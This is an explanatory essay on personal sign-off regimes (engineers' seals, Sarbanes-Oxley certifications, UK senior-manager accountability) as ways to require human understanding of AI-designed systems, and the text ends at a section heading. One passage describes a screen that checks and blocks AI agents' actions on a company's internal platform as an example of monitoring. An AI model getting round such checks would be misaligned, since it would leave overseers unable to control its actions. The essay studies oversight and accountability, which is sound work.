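# Personal sign-off as a way to require human understanding of AI-designed systems

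## What a personal sign-off is, and why AI-designed systems raise the question

A personal sign-off is a formal act by which a named person approves or vouches for a piece of work, a system or a document. Legislators tend to require one where a hidden mistake could ruin or kill people who had no chance to inspect the work, such as on the drawings for a bridge or a company's accounts. The person who signs (the signer) answers for the work by name. Some laws instead make a named person answerable for a whole area of a firm, without requiring a signature on each decision, and that person also counts as a signer.

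An engineer's seal is the clearest example of a personal sign-off. A licensed engineer in Florida who finishes a fire-alarm design signs, seals and dates it, and if the work is careless, the state's licensing board can act against the engineer personally. In a settlement of April 2026, for example, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers barred one engineer from fire protection and fire alarm work until he passes the national examination in that subject. After that, he must list all the completed projects he has signed and sealed, for review six and eighteen months after the board's order. The restriction is on his licence, so it would still apply if he changed employers.

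### Four things a signature can do

The simplest function of a sign-off is to identify who is accountable. Paul Noon, who advises British boards on AI, describes companies that have an AI policy but where nobody could say, without looking it up, who would be accountable if a given system did harm next week. Noon (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that when regulators or courts investigate, they trace who raised the risk, who had oversight and who signed off the output. A signature establishes who is accountable in advance, even if the signer has not read what they signed.

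A sign-off can also make the signer check the work. Someone who may lose their licence over a drawing has a reason to study it before signing, provided they have the time and skill to do so and believe the penalty is real.

A required sign-off also gives the signer the power to refuse. A manager can overrule a junior engineer who objects to a design, but an engineer whose seal the building department requires can stop the project by withholding it. This power is weaker when the employer can quickly find another engineer willing to sign.

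Finally, a sign-off supplies someone to punish. This may deter other signers, and it meets a public demand for punishment. But it works just as well when the signer could have done nothing to prevent the failure. It therefore matters to distinguish the four functions, because a rule can provide a name and someone to punish without leading anyone to check the system.

### Whose penalty, and for what fault

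Most penalties for corporate failures fall on the company. Under personal liability, the signer can also be fined, banned, imprisoned, ordered to pay damages or stripped of a licence. Both the company and an executive were fined after the British bank TSB moved to a new computer system in 2018. In December 2022 two regulators jointly fined TSB £48.65 million for failings in its operational resilience. In April 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The Bank of England said he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed and supervised the outsourcing on which the move depended. His fine was reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he settled early, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023).

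The bank paid roughly 600 times what Abarca paid, but his fine came out of his own pocket. A company's owners bear its fine, and they may have had no part in the decision, while the managers who did may have moved on.

Laws also differ in how much fault they require before anyone pays. Four standards cover most of the ground:

- **Knowing:** the signer was aware that the statement was false. An American executive who certifies a financial report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the act was wilful, under the statute in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*.
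- **Reckless:** the signer saw a serious risk and went ahead. A chief engineer hears that a safety test failed and approves the release without asking for the result.
- **Negligent:** the signer took less care than a competent person would have. Abarca's failure to take reasonable steps is of this kind.
- **Strict:** the signer is liable whatever care they took. American food law comes close: in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others.

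The choice among these standards matters a good deal when the signer does not understand the system. Under a knowing standard, ignorance is close to a defence. Courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but an executive who examined a system and honestly failed to understand it has not knowingly certified anything false. A strict standard would hold that executive liable, but it would punish diligent signers as well as lazy ones.

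### Two kinds of understanding

An AI-designed system is software, a machine, a structure or a model whose design came largely from AI. Requiring a signer to understand such a system could mean two quite different things. Design understanding means being able to explain why the system is built as it is and to answer questions about its parts. Control understanding means knowing how people test, limit and monitor the system, without knowing how it works inside.

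Suppose AI has written a payment system for a bank. The system takes an instruction, debits one account and credits another, and if the network fails halfway, it tries again. To avoid paying twice, it gives every payment a unique number and skips any payment whose number it has already processed. To save storage, it deletes the numbers after 24 hours.

A signer with design understanding can explain all this, and can therefore ask what happens if the network is down for 30 hours. The system would forget the number, try again and pay twice. A signer with control understanding knows that the bank ran a million simulated payments before launch, that a human must approve any payment above £10,000, and that a nightly comparison of the books catches any mismatch. This signer also knows who can shut the system down, but would learn about the double payments only the next morning, unless one of the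 tests happened to include a long outage. But someone who knows the code by heart may not know that a colleague switched off the nightly comparison in March.

Controls can also be based on a misunderstanding of the design, as the supports for a wall in Davenport, Iowa, were. In May 2023, contractors shored up the west wall of an apartment building there and spent three days removing brick from it. The engineering firm thought the brick was a veneer, an outer skin that carries no load, but it was holding the building up. On 28 May, part of the building collapsed despite the supports, and three residents died. Investigators hired by the city traced the collapse to that misunderstanding, Iowa Public Radio (2023) reported. City officials had not ordered the residents out, and told the Associated Press that they had relied on the engineer's assurances that the building was safe (Mcfetridge, Fingerhut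 and Foley, 2023, *Residents of collapsed Iowa building were allowed to stay*).

### How much AI now designs

Until a few years ago, design understanding came from writing the code, because somebody had to write each part of a program and could usually explain it, at least for a while. This is no longer true at the leading AI developers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and by November the figure was 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude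 ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

AI also does research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A screen checked every action before the agents took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000 actions. This illustrates control understanding at scale, because a person can know how the screen works and what it stops even though nobody could follow what 30,000 agents are doing.

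Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have trouble checking them. The evaluation group METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't directly measure its share of the design. In about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). So the people involved generally know what their system is for, but they are losing knowledge of how it works, which is the larger part of understanding a design. The same research found that people in every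 major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, so a working program is no longer good evidence that its maker could explain it.

In principle, engineers could learn how an AI-written system works by reading its code afterwards. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as easy for another engineer to understand and build on as their colleagues' code. The difficulty is the amount of it. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, though it warns that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding tool, said in January that he had submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by AI. With eight-hour days, that comes to about twenty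 minutes per change, including the time it took to ask for it. Cherny is an enthusiast and not an average user, but one of his colleagues also described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Anthropic has responded partly by also using AI to review each proposed change. The company estimates that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer improves safety, but it doesn't increase anyone's understanding of the changes.

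### Why voluntary understanding may not last

A company that worries about this could slow down and study what its AI has built, but its competitors may not. Suppose two firms can each produce a new version of a product in four weeks, or in eight if their engineers must first be able to explain it. Both might prefer that everyone take eight weeks, because a disaster at either firm would hurt the whole industry. But if only one firm takes four weeks, it will release twice as many versions as the other and win customers, who cannot tell which product its makers understand. Each firm therefore has a reason to skip the study whatever the other does, and both end up taking four weeks.

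If a rule bars both firms from releasing a version until a named person has signed for it, and that person cannot safely sign without the extra four weeks, both firms are delayed equally and neither falls behind. The competitive argument for mandatory sign-off is that it could preserve a habit that most firms would like to keep, but that would make any firm keeping it alone lose ground to competitors.

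AI developers already reason in this way about the pace of AI development. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner is and achieve little else, though it expects that it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also expects its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to shift if developers coordinated on pace. A company in the race has an interest in explaining why it cannot stop by itself, so this is weak evidence that it cannot, but better evidence of how the people who would have to understand AI-designed systems see their own position.

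The argument assumes that a firm loses little money by not understanding its systems, but failures can be expensive. TSB's fine alone was £48.65 million, and a firm that expects to pay for its failures has a selfish reason to understand its systems. The argument also requires a rule that covers all serious competitors, including those in other countries. Even then, a regulator can easily check whether someone signed, but has to examine the signer to find out whether they understood the system. A mandate might therefore make every firm sign but still let firms compete by studying their systems as little as possible before signing.

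### Three regimes and four views

Three regimes have dealt with versions of this problem for years. US state laws require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for many buildings and public works. The engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", meaning their direct control and personal supervision.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that sells shares to the American public to sign an officer certification with each periodic report. In it, they vouch for the accounts and the controls behind them.

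The UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) assigns each area of a financial firm to a named senior manager. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator asks whether the manager took "reasonable steps" to prevent it, meaning the steps one could reasonably expect from a person in that post.

Each regime suggests a view of what the signer of an AI-designed system should have to know. On the engineers' view, only a person who directed the work may vouch for it, which requires something close to design understanding. The Sarbanes-Oxley model would let leaders sign for systems they could not have built, as long as they know that the controls work. The British approach responds to the concern that nobody will be answerable, and requires of each manager only what the post allows. Noon points out that British regulators already hold the manager of a business area accountable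 for the AI it uses. Sceptics reject the premise that all three share, and expect a signing requirement to produce rubber-stamping (signing without the examination that the signature implies) and to leave some middle-ranking employee to take the blame for a machine that nobody understood.

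## The view that only those who directed the work may sign: the professional engineer's seal

American engineering law rests on the idea that people can vouch only for decisions they made or directed. In the bank's payment system, for example, a reviewer of the finished code would see that deleting old payment numbers saves storage and would have little reason to object. The person who chose the 24-hour limit knows that it works only if no network failure lasts longer. Finished work shows what its designers decided but seldom what they assumed or never considered, so a reviewer can easily miss the resulting dangers.

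An engineer who follows a design as it takes shape can also change it when the change takes an afternoon, whereas a reviewer who first sees the drawings a week before construction has to raise any problem with a client who has already ordered the steel. A regulator can also test someone's claim to have directed the work, for example by asking why a beam is as deep as it is. On this view, a signature from someone who arrived at the end identifies a person to punish but gives the public little reason to trust the design.

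### From the degree to the disciplinary board

Each American state licenses its own engineers through a board. The boards' joint body, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), drafts a model statute for states to adopt or adapt. The *Model Law* (2023) prohibits anyone from practising engineering without a licence unless the law exempts them. It defines practice broadly, to include the design of buildings, machines, products, processes and systems that could affect public health, safety or welfare.

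The standard path to a licence in NCEES's *Policy manual* (2025) requires an accredited engineering degree, two examinations, one in the fundamentals and one in professional practice, and four years of acceptable experience, or three with a master's degree and two with a doctorate. The examinations cost only $225 and $400, so the years of work are the larger burden. During those years, a beginner makes design decisions and has a senior engineer correct them, which teaches judgement that an examination cannot easily test.

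The licence belongs to the individual, who cannot transfer it. The engineer signs final drawings, specifications and reports and applies a seal, traditionally a stamp and now often a digital file. According to *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), published by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, an engineer who signs and seals a document is legally stating that the work took place under their responsible charge, and certifying that it was competent and met the profession's standard of care. NSPE adds that the engineer's authority overrides even the employer's on matters of public safety within the sealed work.

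The state board enforces the rules on using the seal. It can reprimand or fine engineers, restrict what they may work on, or take away their licences, though how often boards do so is a separate question.

### What responsible charge means

The *Model Law* describes responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision", which leaves plenty of room for argument. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017) narrows this by saying that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion. Other people may make some of the engineering decisions, provided the engineer has the authority to direct and control them. Reviewing drawings after somebody else has prepared them, with no involvement in their development, does not count as responsible charge.

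State rules differ in strictness. *Immediate Personal Supervision*, in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, concerns control over the decisions on which a design's findings, details and judgements rest. *Responsible Charge*, in the California Code of Regulations, is looser because it allows an engineer who "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions, although the engineer must still exercise independent control.

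North Carolina's recently rewritten rule no longer refers to an engineer's employees but requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) explained. Hiring people and supervising them poorly no longer satisfies the rule. The board's lawyer warned that engineers' responsibilities had increased, even though they seem freer to choose who does the drafting, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*.

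### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known test of these ideas is the collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981. Two suspended walkways, one directly above the other, fell onto a crowd of between 1,500 and 2,000 people in the lobby, killing 114 and injuring at least 186.

In the original design, six long steel rods hung from the roof. Each rod passed through a beam of the fourth-floor walkway and continued to a beam of the second-floor walkway, with a nut and washer under each beam to support it. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, found this awkward to make. It proposed two sets of shorter rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from the fourth-floor walkway to the second.

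The change doubles the load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam. If each walkway puts a weight *P* on a single long rod, that nut carries only *P*, because the lower walkway's weight goes into the rod further down. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the same nut carries 2*P*. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and holds the other's ankles, the upper person's grip has to support them both. The rod at the ceiling carries 2*P* in either design, so anyone who checked only that rod would find no difference.

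Federal investigators confirmed this in the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). The original design, with the long rods, already violated the city's building code because the connection would have had only about 60% of the expected strength. The investigators concluded that it would still have held that evening's load, which they estimated at 63 people on the two walkways. The new arrangement essentially doubled the load on the connection, which failed while carrying only 31% of what a connection built to the code should have withstood.

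Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E. International, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, who worked under him, ran the project from day to day. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connection. But his drawings showed what looked like a finished connection and left out the loads that Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed the engineers had designed it. Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer, observes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that either side could have designed the connection, but neither did because of the ambiguity.

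G.C.E. had several chances to catch the mistake. A technician at the firm asked about the switch from one rod to two, and Duncan told him it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Duncan also assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound, without doing the necessary calculations. Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

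After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers grossly negligent, which it defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty. The licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations but struck out one finding about the roof review because the board had not included it in the complaint. The court said the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because their offence was neglecting their duty, not causing the deaths.

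Gillum argued in his defence that engineers customarily leave such connections to fabricators. He testified that he had no authority over the people who drew up Havens's shop drawings and so could not accept responsibility for what they did. He was using the principle behind the seal to excuse himself from answering for work he had not directed. The court replied that Missouri's statute gave him a "non-delegable duty" for projects he sealed. An engineer could let others do the work, but would answer for the whole project unless he attached a signed statement excluding particular documents. Gillum had excluded nothing, and trade custom could not override the statute. The court also pointed out that Missouri exempts fabricators' employees from licensing. If responsibility had passed to them, it would have rested with people the board could not discipline.

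### Does the signer have to direct the work, or only check it?

The disaster is better evidence that a competent engineer must review the work than that the signer must direct it, although it is often cited as proof of the latter. Any competent engineer who had sketched the new connection and added up the loads could have found the problem, even without having taken part in the design. The appeal court remarked that the faults in the original drawings might not have mattered if somebody had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

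Missouri's highest court later read the case in just this way. A builder in the city of Independence had fallen out with its architect, who wanted another $17,000 before he would seal his plans. The builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, changed them, did structural and storm-water calculations and sealed them. The licensing board suspended Bird for three years because he had not supervised the architect's work, although nobody said the plans were substandard.

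The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed this in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008). The statute covered plans that an engineer had "prepared", and the judges held that this did not mean drafted from scratch. Bird had reviewed everything thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it. The judges said the Hyatt engineers' offence was failing to review and check, not failing to supervise. In the same year, Missouri's board adopted a rule for projects with several engineers. *20 CSR 2030-21.020* (2008), in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, requires the engineer of record to review what a specialist submits and confirm in writing that it conforms to the requirements.

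The court distinguished between authors who hold a licence and authors who do not. An engineer may take over a licensed colleague's plans and seal them after a thorough check, as Bird did with the architect's, but may seal an unlicensed subordinate's plans only after directly supervising the work. AI has passed no licensing examination and has no licence to lose, so it belongs with the subordinates, and a thorough check is not enough for an engineer to seal its design.

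### How the profession applies the rule to AI

North Carolina's board has gone furthest. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved on 16 July, apply whether AI assists with a task or produces the final product. The engineer must exercise direct control, oversee all input data, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The board's training slides, presented by Evans (2026) in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, shorten this central requirement to "Work must be reproducible without AI". Under the guidelines, the engineer should also take part in the review while work is in progress, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and keep records of inputs and outputs. Nobody should use AI to work in a field where they are not already competent.

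Much of this restates North Carolina's binding rule on responsible charge, which requires engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions. The reproduction test seems to be the board's own reading of that rule. If the board disciplined an engineer for failing the test, the engineer could argue, as Bird did successfully in Missouri, that the board had demanded more than the law requires.

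NCEES chose a milder standard. In a 2025 position statement, it asks engineers to assess AI output critically, confirm it through independent checks, and document methods, data sources and assumptions. It does not ask them to be able to reproduce the output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not law in Idaho.

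For a simple roof truss, the two standards give much the same result, because a competent engineer can check an AI's truss with ordinary software and could also have designed one. Suppose instead that the AI proposes a roof made of 9,000 thin struts, no two alike, that uses half the steel. The engineer can calculate the force in every strut and confirm that none will fail, so the roof could satisfy NCEES. It would fail North Carolina's test because no engineer would have arrived at that shape unaided.

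*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), Case 24-02 from NSPE's ethics board, describes a hypothetical environmental engineer who no longer has the mentor who used to review his or her work. The engineer turns to AI for two jobs at a site he or she has observed for over a year. For a report on a groundwater contaminant, the engineer gathers the material, has the AI write a first draft, checks the key facts against journal articles, searches for copied phrases and seals the report. The engineer also uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure, but gives them only a cursory look. The client finds that some dimensions don't line up and that safety features required by local regulations are missing.

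The board found that the engineer had kept enough control over the report, and compared the engineer's checking to reviewing an intern's draft. It faulted the engineer, though, for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool and for leaving out technical citations. The plans failed because the engineer had not kept responsible charge of them. The board found nothing inherently wrong with using AI to draft plans. Engineers should set the constraints, challenge the program's recommendations and understand the result before they accept it.

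The case is a weak test because the well-checked report is accurate and the badly checked plans are faulty. It would be harder to judge an error that survives a careful review, or a sound design that nobody examined. The ruling also does not fit well with NSPE's own definition, which the board quoted against the plans, because the engineer also reviewed the report after an AI had drafted it. Gathering the material and refining the prompts may have been enough involvement, but the board did not say how much an engineer needs.

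Others in the profession take a similar view. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an engineering firms' association, drew on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, insurers and licensing officials. It reports the licensing side's view that engineers must stay meaningfully involved throughout and know enough to evaluate AI's analyses independently. One public client put their priority more bluntly: "I care whether the answer is right." The interviewers chose people for their experience, so the agreement among them is weak evidence about ordinary practice.

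### What these standards would forbid

Taken literally, the reproduction test would bar engineers from sealing any AI design that they could not have produced themselves. AI could save them time but not extend what they can design, and the 9,000-strut roof would not be built even if it were safe. An even stricter reading, requiring an identical result, would make the test impossible to pass, since a generative program may give two different designs for the same request. The board presumably means that the engineer could reach an equivalent result. The engineer may still use conventional software to do so, but software makers are rapidly adding AI to engineering tools, so fewer programs may count as independent.

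NSPE's definition would forbid an engineer from giving an AI a brief and reviewing only the finished design, however carefully. The engineer would have to see the options while they were still open and choose among them. AI agents that work for hours without a pause would have to stop at set points so that a person could catch up, which would slow the work because people read slowly.

These two requirements address different failures. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic programmer with 27 AI-written changes in a day, could quite possibly have written any one of them himself, so he might pass a test of whether he could reproduce the work without having read a line of it. A requirement to follow each change as it develops would be much harder to meet at that speed. Conversely, a beginner could watch every step of an AI's work and understand little of it. North Carolina requires both ability and involvement,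 so its standard is the most demanding of these and the closest to requiring design understanding.

The requirement might also help preserve that understanding. If engineers could lose their licences for being unable to work without AI, they would have a reason to keep practising and to make their juniors practise. If beginners instead spend their four years of experience approving an AI's calculations, the profession could eventually run out of people who can pass the reproduction test. The board would then have to drop the requirement or stop the work.

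### Plan stamping

Some engineers seal work they never supervised, usually for a fee. The profession calls this plan stamping. It is hard to spot because the sealed drawing looks the same whether or not the engineer supervised the work.

Boards rely mostly on complaints. In figures that Evans presented for North Carolina, members of the public brought 47% of engineering cases, other professional engineers brought 21%, and inspections departments, which see sealed plans all the time, brought only 5%. A client who is happy with a cheap, quick seal has no reason to report it, so complaints probably reveal bad designs more often than they reveal absent supervision.

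When a board does investigate, the engineer has to produce the evidence. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires engineers to keep records showing that they regularly and effectively supervised their subordinates. In North Carolina, the licensee has the burden of demonstrating responsible charge and must keep calculations, drawings and other documents. The board can therefore ask for these records and have the engineer explain them, without having to prove that the engineer was absent.

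AI weakens the first of these checks. A file of calculations and review notes used to be good evidence that the engineer had done the work, because the file was hard to produce otherwise. Now a program that can draft the plans can also write the file. Questioning the engineer in person is harder to cheat, and boards may have to do more of it.

Forgery is a related problem in which the engineer is a victim and the seal does not even show who is accountable. Evans describes a national rise in fraudulent seals, often from people who offer services on freelancer websites using real engineers' licence numbers. Some have used AI to create the documents. NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on the subject.

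### Work that needs no seal

Much engineering doesn't require a seal. Missouri's statute, for example, exempted full-time employees of manufacturers when their engineering related to the employer's own products. Many states have a similar industrial exemption, and some exempt utilities. The details vary so much that NSPE lists misunderstanding them as a common pitfall for engineers. One argument for the exemption is that a manufacturer can test prototypes to destruction before selling thousands of copies, while a city builds a bridge only once. Another is that a company that sells a dangerous product can expect lawsuits.

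The case is weaker for a gas network, which nobody can test to destruction. On 13 September 2018, workers for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts were replacing an old cast-iron main in the Merrimack Valley with plastic pipe. The regulators that controlled the gas pressure still measured it in the old main. When the crew disconnected that main, the pressure in it dropped, so the regulators let more and more gas into the live network. Fires and explosions killed one person, injured more than 20 and damaged 131 buildings.

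The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the company's plans did not provide for moving the sensing lines to the new pipe. Massachusetts had not required a professional engineer to seal those plans, because it exempted utility work. In November 2018 the NTSB urgently recommended that the state end the exemption, and the state changed its law by the end of the year. In its final report in 2019, the NTSB recommended that 31 other states end their exemptions too.

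The regulators worked as designed, so knowing that the network had automatic pressure control would have reassured an observer until the explosions. To foresee the danger, somebody had to know where the regulators took their readings. This supports requiring people to understand a design, but it doesn't show that requiring a seal would have produced that understanding. The department that knew most about the regulators had no part in reviewing the plans, and a licensed engineer would have had to think of asking it. The Hyatt drawings carried a seal even though nobody had done the crucial calculation.

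Professional licences and seals are largely absent from software, where AI already does most of the writing. NCEES introduced a professional examination in software engineering in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by early 2018, and NCEES withdrew it after the April 2019 sitting. Low demand was to be expected, since few employers required the licence and few laws required a seal on code. NCEES encourages all qualified engineers to get a licence even if the law exempts them, but that gives a programmer little reason to spend years qualifying.

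NSPE wants to change that by holding the people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. Its members would gain work from such a rule, and Missouri's judges warned in Bird's case that licensing exists to protect the public, not the licensees. NSPE has also urged the federal government to have third parties verify AI, with a professional engineer in responsible charge. But an outside verifier would normally arrive after the developers had built the system. By NSPE's definition, that engineer could take responsible charge of the verification but not of the design. The engineer would be vouching for the tests and limits around a system that other people or machines had made.

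## The view that leaders should vouch for the accounts and the controls: Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has company leaders sign off on the checks and limits on other people's work, because a chief executive cannot examine every sale and payment behind the accounts. An outside verifier likewise cannot retrace every decision an AI made in writing a program.

### The excuse that Congress wanted to remove

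Enron, an energy trader, used partnerships to keep more than $500 million of debt off its books. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded at least $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. Companies spread the cost of an investment over several years, so WorldCom could report a profit of $1.5 billion for 2001. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) describes the act as an attempt to deter top officers from joining in such schemes or turning a "blind eye" to them.

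Deliberately ignoring wrongdoing was the harder offence to punish, because a leader could claim that subordinates had hidden it, and prosecutors had to prove otherwise. When the law review comment *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003) appeared, the government had indicted 19 Enron employees but neither of the two top executives. A jury convicted both executives in 2006.

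The trouble also went beyond a few companies. According to *Senate Report 107-205*, by the U.S. Senate's banking committee, public companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, but 150 times a year in 1999 and 2000. The committee wanted management to answer for a company's financial reports, and it noted that recent failures had been blamed partly on defective procedures for monitoring results. It also took up President Bush's proposal that chief executives attest each quarter that the accounts fairly disclosed the information "of which the CEO is aware".

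Congress put both ideas into the law, although they encourage different behavior. If a leader attests only to what he is aware of, he can keep his excuse by staying unaware. Making him answer for the monitoring gives him a duty to find out.

The Congressional Record (2002) shows that the Senate had passed its version by 97 votes to 0. It also includes a speech by Joe Biden, then a senator, who co-wrote the criminal provision. He said the law would tell chief executives to watch their books "and not bury your heads in the sand".

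Before 2002, officers already signed their companies' reports and could be liable for false ones. Congress had also required companies to keep accurate books and accounting controls since 1977, after Lockheed and others bribed foreign officials. But that duty fell on the company, and Lacey and colleagues count two more Lockheed bribery episodes between 1986 and 1995. In 2002, Sarbanes-Oxley made two named people at each company answer for the controls.

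### The six clauses of section 302

Section 302 of the act, now in the U.S. Code (2010), has both officers certify six things in every annual and quarterly report:

1. The officer has reviewed the report. A practice guide, FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, takes this to mean that the officer has read and understood all of it and can give a reason for believing each statement. Some officers may do much less. In a complaint that Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, describes, the regulator alleged that a chief executive had signed both a report and its certification without reading either.
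2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and leaves out nothing that would make its statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. A report that correctly gives last year's sales but omits the loss of the company's biggest customer could fail this clause.
3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements "fairly present" the company's condition and results.
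4. The officers are responsible for the internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and have published their conclusions.
5. The officers have told the company's auditors and its board's audit committee about all significant weaknesses in the controls. They have also reported any fraud by managers, or by other employees with a significant role in the controls, even if the amount is trivial.
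6. The report indicates whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation. In the bank's payment system, this would cover the colleague who switched off the nightly comparison in March.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, turned these clauses into a form. Its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) bars officers from changing the form's wording, even trivially, or having someone else sign for them. An officer therefore cannot add a line explaining that he relied on his staff. The SEC also reads "fairly present" as a broader test than compliance with accounting rules. The company must choose suitable accounting policies, apply them correctly, and disclose whatever else investors need for an accurate picture.

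Section 302 sets no penalty of its own, but a false certification can lead to a civil case by the SEC, a fraud suit by investors, or a ban on running public companies. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, both officers must repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling its shares in the 12 months after it first issued the faulty report. The section does not specify that the misconduct must be the officer's own, so ignorance is a weaker defence there than in a fraud case.

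### The separate criminal certification

Section 906, which is in the criminal part of the U.S. Code, requires a second statement from the same two officers, certifying that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of federal securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. This statement does not mention controls or include the words "based on my knowledge", but an officer's knowledge still decides whether a false statement is a crime. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the officer also does so "willfully". In either case, a court can add a fine or impose one instead.

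The statute does not define "willfully," which in criminal law often means that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful. A finance chief who knows that a report omits a required detail but thinks the omission is a harmless technicality might therefore fall under the lower tier, while one who hides a loan to deceive investors would fall under the higher tier.

Neither tier applies to an officer who honestly believed a false report. Biden assured business leaders that the law would not punish those who acted from "ignorance, mistake, accident or even sloppiness". Even officers who knew a report was false are hard to convict. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the section, was acquitted in 2005.

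The 2003 law review comment called the two certifications redundant and confusing, and urged Congress to merge them. Both cover the accounts, but only section 302 has the officers vouch for the controls, which are the most relevant part for AI-designed systems.

### Vouching for the system instead of the transactions

If a company records 30 million transactions in a quarter, a chief executive who spent one second on each, without sleeping, would need 347 days to review them. But the chief executive can know that one employee approves each purchase and another pays for it, that someone compares the books with the bank's statements every month, and that every sale above $1 million goes to headquarters for approval. This is control understanding, and it allows the chief executive to explain, without having seen any invoices, how the company would catch a false one.

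Clause 4 requires somewhat more than a list of controls, because the officers must certify that they designed the controls. Few chief executives have done so personally, and the SEC's later wording lets officers certify that other people designed the controls under their supervision. This resembles an engineer's responsible charge, though an officer must have directed only the design of the controls and not the work behind each number.

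The SEC let each company develop its own process, suited to its business, for evaluating the controls. It recommended that companies form a committee, perhaps including the controller, the senior lawyer and the head of risk, to decide what investors need to know. It also warned that a company with inadequate procedures could face enforcement even if its reports were accurate, much as the Hyatt engineers could have faced discipline without a collapse.

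### From the warehouse to the chief executive

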